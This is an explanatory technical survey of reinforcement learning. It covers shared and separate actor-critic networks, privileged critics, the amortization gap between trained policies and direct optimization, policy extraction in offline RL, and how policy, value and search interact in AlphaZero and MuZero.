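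Late separation had the best median score on new Procgen levels, while full separation had a slightly higher mean. Late separation took 3 to 5 GPU hours, compared with 5 to 10 for full separation. Early separation did worse than late separation, even though it gave each task more layers of its own. Nafi and colleagues suggest that the longer actor branch received too little of the critic's training signal. Their fully separate version avoided this by using DAAC's advantage head and separate training phases, so the four designs differ in more than the number of shared layers.

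The exception was Plunder, a game with an on-screen countdown timer, where only full separation worked. The timer is very useful for predicting the remaining reward but much less useful for deciding which ship to shoot. Maps of the pixels that most affected each network's output showed that the partly separated actor responded to the whole timer bar, while the fully separate actor responded to the enemy ships and the end of the bar.

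### What the two networks encode

Test scores are only indirect evidence of what a network has learned. Garcin and colleagues measured its features using mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. They trained shared and separate versions of PPO, PPG and DCPG, a variant of PPG from *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022). At the end of training, they sampled 4,096 time steps and estimated how much the features revealed about four things. For PPO on Procgen, separation changed the estimates as follows, relative to a shared network:

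| What the features reveal | Actor | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level this is | −20% | +35% |
| The return that follows | +37% | +41% |
| Which action led from one observation to the next | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two observations are consecutive | −96% | +324% |

The first row supports Raileanu and Fergus's argument. Garcin and colleagues also prove that the gap between an actor's average return on its training levels and on all levels is at most

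√(2D² I(Z; L) / |L|)

where I(Z; L) is the information that the actor's features carry about the level, |L| is the number of training levels, and D is a bound on the range of possible returns. Less information about the level lowers this limit, though the actual gap may be far below it.

Their assembly-line example shows why the most compact features for one task can be useless for the other. The critic only needs to distinguish states with different values. A good part and a defective part can have the same value if the actor would handle both correctly. An actor limited to the critic's features could not tell the two parts apart. Its best policy would be to reject everything, because accepting a defective part ends the episode. A large enough shared network could hold both kinds of information, but in the Procgen experiments separate networks outperformed a shared one with four times as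 many parameters.

PPG's periodic distillation makes the actor's and critic's features more alike. In PPO with separate networks, the actor's features kept about 52 percent of the information about the level in its observations, while the critic's kept 88 percent. In PPG, the actor's features kept 76 percent and the critic's kept 82 percent. PPG still performed well, apparently because its auxiliary phase uses much larger and more varied batches. Garcin and colleagues found that this variety improved performance, and they conclude that the actor benefits from value information that holds across levels.

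PPO with separate networks also beat the shared version in Garcin and colleagues' tests, but not in Cobbe and colleagues'. This may be because Garcin and colleagues gave the critic nine passes over each batch and the actor one. They measured only on-policy methods, which learn from the current policy's data. Their measurements show what information the features contain, but the actor may not use all of it.

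### The critic's influence on experience

The 37 percent rise in the actor's value information is odd because no value training reached that network. Garcin and colleagues considered whether the actor's network had become better at extracting value information or the critic had steered the actor toward observations that contained more of it. The actor's features kept 89 percent of the available value information with a shared network and 90 percent with separate ones. The observations had become more informative, which supports the second explanation. Changing the critic's training objective also changed the information in the actor's observations, and this steering generally made performance worse.

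A critic used only as a baseline doesn't change the average update, but it can still influence exploration because it affects individual updates, and each of those changes the policy that collects the next data. *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two equally common levels. One action earns 1 in the easy level and 0.2 in the hard level, while the other earns 0.9 and 0, so the first action is better in both. As the policy improves, the prediction of a critic that can't tell the levels apart approaches 0.6. The worse action then has an advantage of +0.3 in the easy level, and the better action has an advantage of −0.4 in the hard level. The actor still learns to choose the better action eventually, but many updates along the way make that action less likely.

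Liu and colleagues address this by telling only the critic which level is being played. Giving the critic a separate value head for each level raised the average score on unseen Procgen levels by 40.8 percent. In BipedalWalker, where a simulated two-legged robot crosses varied terrain, the score on new terrain rose from 90.7 to 190.4. Making the ordinary critic about five times larger did not produce this gain. When they also gave the terrain's identity to the actor, performance collapsed on both training and new terrain.

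### When the critic has information the actor lacks

A level's identity is one kind of privileged information, which is available during training but not deployment. A simulator can also give the critic the exact positions of objects hidden from the actor's camera. *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2025) proves that giving a linear critic the full state removes errors that arise when different states look the same to the actor.

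Ebi, Ernst and colleagues (2025), in *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic*, prove that such a critic does not bias the actor's expected update if its values are correct. Let h be the history of observations and actions available to the actor, and i the critic's extra information. Then

E[Q(h, i, a) | h] = Q(h, a)

The actor therefore learns from the critic's scores averaged over everything the actor cannot observe, and the action with the highest average score may not score highest in any individual case. Suppose the warehouse corridor is blocked 30 percent of the time. The critic's input includes whether it is blocked, but the robot would have to give up 0.05 in reward to check.

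| Action | Corridor clear (70%) | Corridor blocked (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the corridor | 1.0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Take the ramp | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Check, then choose | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.89 |

The critic ranks the corridor first when it is clear and the ramp first otherwise. It never ranks checking first, even though checking is the robot's best policy. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) describes the same problem in learning from demonstrations, where a fully informed expert never demonstrates the exploration that a less informed learner needs.

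More training can't remove this mismatch. *RAIL* (Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork, 2026) formally explains why, for a policy that imitates a better-informed teacher. If two states look the same to the student but the teacher acts differently in them, the student must respond the same way in both, so it can't match the teacher in both. The argument also applies to a better-informed critic that ranks different actions highest in the two states. RAIL avoids the problem by training the teacher only on features that the student can also get from its observations.

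The critic also needs the actor's history. Baisero and Amato (2021), in *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, show that a critic given only the hidden state generally produces biased values, or has no well-defined value to learn. In the warehouse, the hidden state would include whether the corridor is blocked but not whether the robot has already checked, which affects what the robot will do next. They therefore give the critic both the state and the history. *Memory-State Critic for Asymmetric Actor-Critic with Application to Vision-Based Pursuit-Evasion* (2026) supplies the history by passing the critic the actor's memory, and blocks the critic's gradient from changing that memory. The critic then has extra information even though it shares an encoder with the actor.

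### Different features and different goals

None of these experiments tested whether the actor and critic had different goals. An actor and critic that learn different features can still have the same goal, as in the assembly line example. Two heads on one trunk can also have different goals if they rely on different features. Separate networks may make some mistaken goals less likely by keeping features such as background color out of the actor's network, but the actor can still learn such features from its own rewards.

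Comparing the actor's choices with the critic's rankings can also be misleading. The robot that checks the corridor disagrees with its critic on every trip, although both serve the goal of delivering boxes as efficiently as possible. To test fairly whether a disagreement is evidence of a different goal, one would first give the actor the critic's information, or average the critic's scores over what the actor cannot observe.

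## What is lost when a trained policy replaces optimization at decision time?

A trained policy acts quickly, but its choices score somewhat worse than the best available, and it can't respond when someone changes the evaluator. The shortfall is often small in situations like those in training and can be large elsewhere. A lower score does not always mean worse behavior, because a policy that optimizes its evaluator less thoroughly also exploits the evaluator's mistakes less.

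### Direct and amortized optimization

A system that uses direct optimization solves a new problem each time it acts. In state s, it computes

a*(s) = argmaxₐ Q(s, a)

by searching, sampling or following gradients. A chess program that searches from the current position works this way. It needs the rules, a way to score positions and enough computing time, but no examples of good play.

Amortized optimization does most of the work in advance. Training adjusts the weights φ of a network f so that its outputs score well on average over the training states:

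φ* = argmax E[Q(s, f(s; φ))], taken over φ

The system then acts by computing f(s; φ*), which takes one pass through the network. The computation used in training is spread over every later use, which is why the method is called amortized.

Direct optimization searches for the best action in one state, while amortized optimization searches for weights that all states share. A change to the weights that improves the action in one state may therefore worsen the action in another. After training, the policy also chooses actions without using Q.

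Designers can instead amortize by imitation, training the network to minimize the average difference between f(s; φ) and a direct optimizer's recorded solutions a*(s), as in planner distillation. Imitation can give a different policy from training on the evaluator's scores. Suppose a robot can avoid a pillar by moving 1 meter left or 1 meter right, with equal scores. If half the recorded solutions go left and half go right, a network that minimizes squared error will learn their average and steer the robot into the pillar. Training on the scores would not favor that path, because it scores worse than going left or right.

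Extra computing power brings a direct optimizer closer to the best action in the current state, but it brings an amortized optimizer closer to the best fit to its training data. That better fit may not help in a new state unless the designers use some of the extra power to generate more varied data.

### Two sources of error

The term "amortization gap" comes from research on variational autoencoders, models that learn to generate data such as images from short hidden codes. Training requires knowing which codes could have produced a given image x. Computing the exact probability distribution over codes takes too much computation, so researchers approximate it with a simpler distribution q, usually a bell curve for each number in the code. They score q by L[q], which is never higher than log p(x), the log-probability that the model assigns to the image. Direct optimization would fit q separately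 to each image, but a variational autoencoder instead trains an encoder network that outputs q in one pass.

Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, split the total shortfall in two:

log p(x) − L[q] = (log p(x) − L[q*]) + (L[q*] − L[q])

Here q* is the best bell curve for that image. The first bracket is the approximation gap, which exists because even the best bell curve doesn't match the true distribution. The second is the amortization gap, which exists because the encoder doesn't output the best bell curve.

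To measure the gaps, Cremer and colleagues optimized q separately for each of up to 1,000 training images per dataset, and estimated log p(x) with two sampling methods that require more computation. They reported the gaps in nats, and a gap of 1 nat is a factor of about 2.7 in probability.

| Images | Approximation gap | Amortization gap |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.43 | 1.34 |
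| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 3.06 | 4.22 |
| CIFAR-10, simplified (photographs) | 14.75 | 37.47 |

The amortization gap was the larger gap on the two harder datasets, even though the encoder had trained on these images. Larger encoders reduced it from 1.34 to 1.11 on MNIST and from 4.22 to 3.09 on Fashion-MNIST, so limited capacity explains only part of it.

Cremer and colleagues also found that the rest of the model adapts to the approximation. The best bell curve fell 1.43 nats short when they trained the MNIST model with bell curves, but about 25 nats short when they trained it with a more flexible distribution, because this training didn't push the model to keep its codes simple. A small measured gap may therefore mean the model has learned to suit its approximation.

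A critic scores actions as if the current policy will make all later choices, so a gap measured in one state doesn't include what the system would gain by also choosing better afterwards.

### A worked example

Marino, Piché and colleagues (2020), in *Iterative Amortized Policy Optimization*, carry the definition over to policies. Let J(π) be the evaluator's score for a policy's action probabilities in a given state. Then

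J(trained policy) ≤ J(best policy of the same kind in that state)

and the amortization gap is the difference between the two sides. "Of the same kind" means that if the trained policy can only output bell curves, the comparison is with the best bell curve.

Suppose the evaluator is Q(s, a) = −(a − s²)², so the best action in state s is s², which scores 0. The policy must be a straight line, a = ws + b, and it trains on states spread evenly from 0 to 1. The best slope is the covariance of s and s² divided by the variance of s. Both equal 1/12, so w = 1. The intercept is then the average of s² minus the average of s, or 1/3 − 1/2 = −1/6. The best linear policy is therefore a = s − 1/6, and its average loss over the training states is 1/180, or about 0.0056.

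| State | Best action | Policy's action | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.17 | 0.028 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.007 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.028 |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 1.33 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.83 | 4.69 |

At s = 2 the loss is about 845 times the training average, although the evaluator is still exactly right there. A direct optimizer using the same evaluator would choose 4 and have zero loss.

All of this loss is amortization gap, because the policy could output the best action in any single state if it had to fit only that state. Suppose the policy must also add random variation with a standard deviation of 0.1. The variation increases the loss by 0.01 in every state, however well the policy is trained, and this increase is the approximation gap. It is larger than the average amortization gap on the training states, but negligible compared with the amortization gap at s = 2.

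More data from the same range would not change the line, but training on states from 0 to 2 would change it to a = 2s − 2/3 and cut the loss at s = 2 to 0.44. The average loss between 0 and 1 would then rise from 0.0056 to 0.089, because a straight line can't fit both ranges well. A neural network could fit both, but a small gap on its training states would not guarantee a small gap elsewhere. If trained only on states from 0 to 1, it could fit that range almost perfectly and still output nearly anything at s = 2.

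Direct optimization has the opposite weakness. Suppose the evaluator was also learned from states between 0 and 1, and its score at s = 2 wrongly peaks at an action of 7. A direct optimizer would choose 7, for a true loss of 9, while the straight-line policy would have a loss of 4.69. The policy does better here because it is too simple to follow the false peak. *Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018) argues similarly that encoders with too much capacity generalize worse, and that limiting their capacity can keep the whole model from overfitting.

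### Letting the policy consult its critic

Marino and colleagues tested whether better optimization improves soft actor-critic (SAC). An ordinary SAC policy network takes in the state and outputs the mean and standard deviation of a bell curve over actions. In their method, called iterative amortization, the network also receives its current mean and standard deviation, and the gradient of SAC's objective J (the expected Q-value plus a bonus for variety) with respect to them. The gradient shows how to adjust the curve to raise J, and the network outputs a revised curve. It starts with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and revises the curve five times before each action. The network learns how to use the gradient during training, but the system still needs the critic to compute the gradient whenever it acts.

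The iterative policy matched or beat the ordinary one on every task tested in MuJoCo, a physics simulator where the agent controls bodies such as a one-legged hopper or a four-legged "ant". Two standard direct optimizers needed more than ten times as many iterations as the iterative policy to reach comparable scores from the critic.

Marino and colleagues estimated the amortization gap in 100 states that the policy had visited. In each state, they started from the policy's output, ran 100 steps of gradient ascent on J, and took the increase in J as the gap. They used the learned critic to estimate J because measuring true returns would have required running the environment many times. They chose a local search because a critic is usually most accurate near the current policy's actions, so the estimate can miss a better action far from the policy's choice. In every environment, iterative policies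 had smaller gaps on average than ordinary ones.

The tests do not support the explanation that the iterative policy performs better because it chooses higher-scoring actions. When Marino and colleagues gave a finished SAC policy 50 extra steps of gradient ascent before each action, its performance did not noticeably change. Giving the iterative policy five extra revisions shrank its estimated gap further but did not generally improve its performance, which fell slightly on HalfCheetah and Walker2d. The gaps were small compared with J itself, and some of the extra optimization probably exploited errors in the critic.

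Better optimization mattered mainly during training. It led agents to try the actions that the critic rated highest, and the results could correct the critic. The iterative policy also explored more widely, because different runs of the revision process could settle on different good actions in the same state. To separate the two effects, Marino and colleagues gave ordinary SAC an action distribution that could have several peaks. This removed SAC's disadvantage on Hopper and Walker2d but not on HalfCheetah. They conclude that exploration was the main factor and that more accurate optimization also contributed.

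The stronger optimizer also worsened value overestimation, since it was better at finding actions that the critic overrated. The usual remedy, taking the lower of two critics' scores, was no longer enough. For two critics, the lower score equals their mean minus their standard deviation, so Marino and colleagues generalized it to

mean − β × standard deviation

and raised β from 1 to 1.5 on Hopper and 2.5 on the other tasks. If two critics score an action 1.0 and 0.8, the target falls from 0.8 at β = 1 to 0.65 at β = 2.5. Ordinary SAC kept β = 1, because raising it did not help there. The performance comparison is therefore between two separately tuned systems, which makes it harder to credit the optimizer alone.

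Marino and colleagues also replaced the value estimator without retraining the policy. On HalfCheetah, they took an iterative policy trained with an ordinary critic and connected it to a new estimator, which used a learned model of the environment to look two steps ahead. The policy immediately performed as well as an agent trained with the new estimator. An ordinary SAC policy could not have responded to the change, because it does not take the critic as an input. The experiment resembles a revaluation test, but an easy one, because both estimators measured the same reward. It did not show whether the policy would adjust its actions if the new estimator assigned higher value to a different outcome.

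### Turning a value function into a policy

Marino and colleagues' agents could correct their critics by gathering new experience. In offline reinforcement learning, a system learns from a fixed dataset and can't check whether an action that the critic favors works. Many methods first learn a value function and then train a policy from it. This second step is called policy extraction. Researchers had generally blamed poor results on the value function.

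Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, tested this by varying separately how much data the value function and the policy received. They ran 15,488 training runs in eight environments, using three ways of learning values and three ways of extracting a policy:

- Advantage-weighted regression (AWR) imitates the dataset's actions, giving each a weight of exp(α(Q(s, a) − V(s))), so that better actions count for more.
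- DDPG+BC trains the policy to raise the critic's score directly, while also rewarding it for imitating the dataset.
- Sampling-based selection (SfBC) trains a policy only to imitate the dataset. When the system acts, it samples several actions from this policy and takes the one with the highest Q.

The extraction method often affected performance more than the value-learning method did. DDPG+BC matched or beat AWR in 15 of 16 settings, and some of the differences were large. The table gives average scores for a selection of tasks, with the value-learning method in brackets.

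| Task | AWR | DDPG+BC | SfBC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated walker, exploratory data (IQL) | 99 | 191 | 140 |
| Simulated cheetah, exploratory data (SARSA) | 78 | 131 | 89 |
| Four-legged robot reaching goals in a maze (CRL) | 37 | 58 | 51 |
| Four-legged robot, single maze task (IQL) | 12 | 17 | 24 |
| Robot arm controlled from images (IQL) | 23 | 20 | 14 |

In each row, all three policies came from the same kind of value function, so AWR's low scores on the walker reflect information in the critic that the policy didn't use. Park and colleagues suggest three reasons for AWR's weakness. It can only blend actions in the dataset, while DDPG+BC can move somewhat beyond them if the critic's score keeps rising. A few examples can dominate its training, since an example with weight e¹⁰ counts about 3,000 times as much as one with weight e². Because every weight is positive, AWR can make even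 bad actions more likely when data is limited.

Values remained the main constraint in the single maze task, where the system had to learn from long, poor-quality attempts with rare rewards.

Park and colleagues then examined where the policies made errors by comparing each policy's actions with an expert's in the training states, in held-out states from the same dataset, and in the states the policy reached when it ran. They continued training the policies with new experience on six tasks. In many of these tasks, errors in the training and held-out states stayed flat while errors in the states the policy reached fell, and errors in the states it reached best predicted performance. The same happens at s = 2 in the worked example, where the policy is already about as good as it can be on its training states and fails beyond them.

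One of their remedies is to adjust each action when the system acts:

a ← a + β ∇ₐQ(s, a)

In the worked example, the policy's action at s = 2 is 1.83 and the slope of Q there is 4.33. One adjustment with β = 0.25 moves the action to 2.92 and cuts the loss from 4.69 to 1.17. In the experiments, this adjustment improved on the original policies in many of the eight tasks, often by a wide margin. Extra optimization had not helped Marino and colleagues' SAC policies, probably because those policies were tested on the kinds of states they were trained on and already came close to optimizing the critic.

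### Using the critic only when acting

Some later work trains the policy without the critic. Lin, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, train a policy only to imitate the dataset and then freeze it. When the system acts, the policy proposes N actions and a separately trained critic picks one. Across 30 simulated robot tasks, this method had an average success rate of 68.5 percent, compared with 47.9 percent for a policy trained using the same type of critic.

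The number of candidates determines how much direct optimization the system does. The success rates below are for two groups of tasks: a button puzzle and moving two cubes with a robot arm.

| Candidates | Puzzle | Two cubes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 5% |
| 2 | 32% | 69% |
| 4 | 64% | 77% |
| 8 | 76% | 69% |
| 16 | 78% | 69% |
| 32 | 76% | 62% |

With one candidate action, the critic had no influence and the system almost always failed. Choosing at random among 32 candidates succeeded only 7 percent of the time on the cube tasks, so the improvement with more candidates came from the critic's ranking. But performance fell when there were too many candidates. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the critic often overrating unusual actions, which are more common in larger samples. The decline was steeper with a weaker critic, with success on the cube tasks falling from 26 percent with 4 candidates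 to 11 percent with 32.

Because the policy is frozen, a designer can change the system's behavior immediately by pairing the policy with a different critic. But the critic can only choose among actions the policy proposes, so the system still cannot choose a good action that is missing from the dataset.

*Test-Time Gradient Guidance of Flow Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses the critic to shape the action as the policy produces it. The policy is a flow model, which turns random noise into an action over several small steps. At each step, the system also adjusts the action in the direction that raises Q. The critic was trained only on finished actions, so its gradient is unreliable for unfinished ones. The method therefore makes a quick estimate of the finished action and uses the critic's gradient there. It outperformed earlier methods that optimize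 only when acting and was competitive with the best methods that train the policy on the critic.

*What Matters for Batch Online Reinforcement Learning in Robotics?* (2025) similarly finds that, for robots that alternate between collecting a batch of data and training on it, sampling actions and choosing among them by Q works significantly better than training the policy to maximize Q. This may be because a policy trained that way adapts poorly when new data changes the mix of actions.

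These results partly conflict with those of Park and colleagues (2024), who found that training the policy on the critic usually beat sampling. The newer imitation policies may explain some of the difference. Flow models can represent several distinct good actions in the same state, which gives the critic better candidates.

Training on the critic can also be made more robust. In TD3+BC, an offline method related to DDPG+BC, a single setting controls how far the policy may move from the dataset's actions to get higher scores from the critic. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (Choi, Cho and Hong, 2026) divides that movement among four policies, each kept close to the one before it. On nine simulated movement tasks, this made little difference at cautious settings, where the average task score rose from 66.6 to 69.1, but at moderately aggressive settings the average rose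 from 41.9 to 79.9. The reason is not entirely clear, because the average was about the same in a control experiment that kept the later policies close to the first one instead. Using several policies also changes how the critic trains, because the cautious first policy supplies the actions in the critic's training targets.

### Long tasks

Even with better policy extraction, the values still need to be accurate. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) tested standard methods with more expressive policies, datasets of up to a billion steps, and test goals within the range of the data. The methods still leveled off well below full success on four long robot tasks, and all failed completely at rearranging eight cubes.

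The paper attributes this partly to errors that accumulate in the value function. When a critic bootstraps, an error near the goal spreads back toward the start. The paper demonstrates this with a simulated combination lock, in which one of two actions in each state moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the beginning. With locks of 256 to 4,096 states, a critic that learned over 64 steps at a time kept performing well for longer than a one-step critic. Both were about equally consistent with their own targets, but the one-step critic's estimates were much further from the true values.

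Long tasks also make amortization harder. Even with a perfect value function, the policy has to learn the best action for every combination of state and distant goal, which in a maze depends on the whole layout. Park and colleagues' method, SHARSA, reduces the difficulty by splitting the policy in two. One part proposes several intermediate goals, a value function picks the best one, and the other part chooses actions to reach it. SHARSA and a variant were the only methods to make real progress on all four tasks, though neither mastered them all. SHARSA trains both parts by imitation, so values influence its behavior only through the choice of intermediate goal.

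*Horizon Adaptive Offline Policy Learning via Value Stitching* (2026) combines the two diagnoses. In its account, policy extraction is often the key factor in final performance, but value learning sets the upper limit on that performance and remains a bottleneck on long tasks.

*Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that shortening the horizon by training only on fixed-length segments can make the best policy indistinguishable from a worse one, even with unlimited data. Suppose two routes through a warehouse look equally good for the first ten steps, but one leads to a locked door at the twelfth. A method that compares only the first ten steps cannot tell which route is better.

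## How far do AlphaZero's policy, value estimates and search disagree?

AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, combines a trained policy, a value function and a search procedure. In chess, it plays far better when it searches than when it follows its raw policy. After training, its successor MuZero gains much less from search in many video games. In small games that researchers can solve exactly, AlphaZero's value estimates are sometimes badly wrong even when it plays perfectly. It is less clear how often the policy and the value estimates contradict each other, because the main measure of disagreement can be high even when both are right.

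### How the parts train one another

AlphaZero has one neural network with two output heads. For a position s, the policy head assigns a probability p(a|s) to each legal move a, and these probabilities are called the raw policy. The value head outputs v(s), a forecast of the final result for the player whose turn it is, where 1 is a win, 0 a draw and −1 a loss.

Before each move, the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which builds its tree through repeated simulations. Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, describe each simulation as follows:

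1. The search starts at the current position and moves down the tree. At each position it takes the move with the highest score, Q(s, a) + c p(a|s) √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a)).
2. When it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, it adds the position, and the network supplies move probabilities and a value.
3. It passes the value back up the path and updates the average value and visit count of each move along the way.

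Here N(s, a) is how often the search has tried move a from position s, N(s) is the total for all moves, and Q(s, a) is the average value of the positions it reached through a. The rest of the score is a bonus, scaled by the constant c, for moves that the raw policy favors and the search has rarely tried.

Suppose a position has two legal moves. The raw policy gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, but the second move is better. A search that tried both would find average values of 0.2 and 0.6. With c = 3, and untried moves starting at Q = 0, the first 11 simulations go to the first move. The first move's bonus shrinks as its visits add up while the second move's bonus grows, so the 12th simulation tries the second move.

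The search policy comes from the visit counts:

π(a|s) = N(s, a)^(1/τ) / Σ_b N(s, b)^(1/τ)

When the temperature τ is 1, each move's probability is its share of the search visits, and lowering τ raises the probability of the most visited move. The program picks its move from these probabilities, so the raw policy guides the search but does not choose moves directly.

AlphaZero plays complete games against itself in this way and stores the search policy π for each position, along with the game's final result z. Training then adjusts the network's weights θ to minimize

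(z − v)² − Σₐ π(a|s) log p(a|s) + k‖θ‖²

The first term of the loss moves the value estimate toward the game's actual result. The second moves the raw policy toward the search policy, and the third keeps the weights small. The updated network then guides the next round of searches, so AlphaZero repeatedly distills its own search into the network.

Training on the results of a short search can make the raw policy worse. In the example, a search of 10 simulations would never try the second move, which is the better one, so training would push the raw policy further toward the first. AlphaZero reduces this risk by running 800 simulations per move and, during training, adding random noise to the raw policy's probabilities at the start of each search.

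No term in AlphaZero's loss compares the policy p with the value v. Suppose the policy head puts 99 percent on a winning move while the value head outputs −0.9 for the same position. If the position comes up in training and the program wins, the squared error between the outcome and the value is 1.9² = 3.61, and training will correct the value, but the contradiction can remain if the position never comes up.

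The value head also predicts results for a player that searches, which can differ from the raw policy's results. Suppose a player can win a position only by finding three difficult moves in a row. The search finds all three, but the raw policy plays each with a probability of one half. A value of 1 is then correct, even though the raw policy would win only one game in eight. The value can also differ from the result of perfect play, because the searching player can make mistakes. If that player usually wins from a theoretically won position but sometimes lets the opponent draw, the correct value is below 1.

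MuZero extends the method to settings where the program doesn't know the rules. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes a network trained to turn an observation into a hidden state and to predict the reward and next hidden state for any action. The search runs on these predictions. In board games, the value head still learns from final results. In Atari games, which can last 30 minutes, its target is the reward over the next several steps plus the search's value estimate after those steps. The value head there therefore learns partly from searches that relied on earlier versions of it.

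### What the search optimizes

Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, showed that AlphaZero's visit counts approximate the solution to an optimization problem. Let q be the list of search values for the moves, p the raw policy, and y any set of move probabilities. The search policy approximates the y that maximizes

q·y − λ KL(p, y)

The first part is the average value of a move chosen according to y, and the second is a penalty for departing from the raw policy. The solution is

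y(a) = λ p(a) / (α − q(a))

where α is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. The weight on the penalty is λ = c√N / (|A| + N), where N is the number of simulations and |A| the number of legal moves. In a long search λ is small, so the values matter more and the raw policy less.

The proof shows that, at every step, AlphaZero's selection rule picks the move for which an extra visit would increase this objective fastest. Visit counts are whole numbers, so they can't match the solution exactly. Grill and colleagues show that if the solution stayed fixed during a search, no move's probability would be off by more than (|A| − 1)/(|A| + N), which is about 3.5 percentage points for 30 legal moves and 800 simulations.

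In the example with two moves and c = 3, λ is 1 after 4 simulations and 0.1 after about 900. The solutions are:

| | α | First move (q = 0.2) | Second move (q = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw policy | | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| λ = 1 | 1.261 | 0.9 / 1.061 = 0.85 | 0.1 / 0.661 = 0.15 |
| λ = 0.1 | 0.613 | 0.09 / 0.413 = 0.22 | 0.01 / 0.0128 = 0.78 |

After a few simulations, the search policy is still close to the raw policy. After about 900, it puts most of the probability on the second move, whereas the values alone would put all of it there.

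*Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (Frankston and Howard, 2026) interprets α as essentially the score that all moves share at the solution. The search always visits the move with the highest score, and each visit reduces that move's bonus, so the scores gradually even out. Frankston and Howard used the formula to build a faster search that computes the solution at every position in the tree, starting from the ends of the branches. Networks trained with this search took about a third of the time to match the quality of networks trained with the usual search.

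The formula also shows how an AlphaZero-style search would do on the revaluation test. Suppose an engineer cuts the corridor's score to −1, which makes the ramp the best option, but the warehouse robot's raw policy still takes the corridor 98 percent of the time. If the search has found the new scores, it takes the ramp 94 percent of the time at λ = 0.1. At λ = 1, it takes the ramp 45 percent of the time and the corridor 54 percent. The evaluator still influences behavior, but how much depends on the amount of search. A very short search might never try the ramp, and so never find its better score.

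Grill and colleagues also tested a version of MuZero that used the exact solution in place of visit counts. In the Atari game Ms. Pacman, this version did much better than ordinary MuZero when both used 5 simulations per move, and only slightly better when both used 50. With 5 simulations, most of the benefit came from training the raw policy on a better target. Visit counts from so few simulations are too coarse to reflect the preferences implied by the search values.

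### How much search adds

*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) reports a chess tournament that compares policy, value estimates and search directly. AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that builds on AlphaZero's method, each played in three forms. The first played the raw policy's preferred move. The second used only the value network, choosing the legal move that left the opponent with the lowest value estimate. The third ran a search of 400 simulations.

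| | Raw policy | Value network | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, tournament rating | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela, tournament rating | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |
| AlphaZero, puzzles solved | 56.1% | 82.0% | 95.6% |
| Leela, puzzles solved | 88.6% | 95.9% | 99.6% |

The standard Elo formula gives AlphaZero's raw policy an expected score of only about 2 percent against its own search. But the difference in strength doesn't show how often they choose different moves, since one blunder can lose a game. The puzzle results have a similar limitation, because a solution counts only if every move is right. A policy with an independent 82 percent chance of finding each correct move would solve only 55 percent of three-move puzzles.

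In both engines, the value network produced better moves than the raw policy. But it evaluated the position after every legal move, typically about 30 of them, while the policy head used only the current position. The comparison therefore reflects both the value head's accuracy and the benefit of looking one move ahead.

Leela's raw policy was only 178 Elo points weaker than AlphaZero with search, but adding search to that policy made Leela 566 points stronger. Ruoss and colleagues warn that comparisons between engines come with many caveats, including differences in training. Still, the result shows that search can add a lot to a strong raw policy.

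Longer searches helped MuZero more in Go than in Atari games. Schrittwieser and colleagues gave a trained MuZero different amounts of time to search. In Go, its play kept improving up to 10 seconds per move, about 100 times longer than the searches used in training. In Atari games, its scores improved slightly up to about 100 simulations and then leveled off. The policy also did well in Atari without search, which suggests that it had already learned most of what search could add. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that MuZero's learned model may also be less accurate in Atari, which would limit the benefit of longer searches.

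*On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) separates three uses of search in MuZero: producing training targets, choosing actions during training, and choosing actions in the final test. It compares five versions of MuZero on eight tasks, including Atari games, simulated robots, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and Go on a small board. In the table, 0 percent is the score of a random policy and 100 percent is the score of full MuZero.

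| Where the system used search | Median score |
|---|---|
| One step of look-ahead for training targets only | 46.7% |
| Full search for training targets | 68.5% |
| Full search for choosing actions in training | 66.7% |
| Full search for both | 90.3% |
| Full search for both, and in the final test | 100% |

By the end of training, the raw policy already had most of the benefit of search. In a separate comparison, turning search off in the final test reduced the full system's performance by 7.4 percentage points. Only Go and Acrobot, a task of swinging up a two-jointed arm, benefited strongly from search in the final test. Using 625 simulations per move, far more than in training, lowered the median score by 4.7 points compared with the usual number.

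Hamrick and colleagues then replaced the tree search with a breadth-first search, which tries every action in turn and ignores the raw policy. Performance collapsed, even with a perfect simulator in place of the learned model. Sokoban has five actions, so a breadth-first search of five simulations only compares the values of the five possible next states. It did much worse than the raw policy. Hamrick and colleagues attribute this to large value errors for actions that the policy rarely takes. In Ruoss and colleagues' chess engines, however, the value network outperformed the raw policy, so neither is always better at choosing actions.

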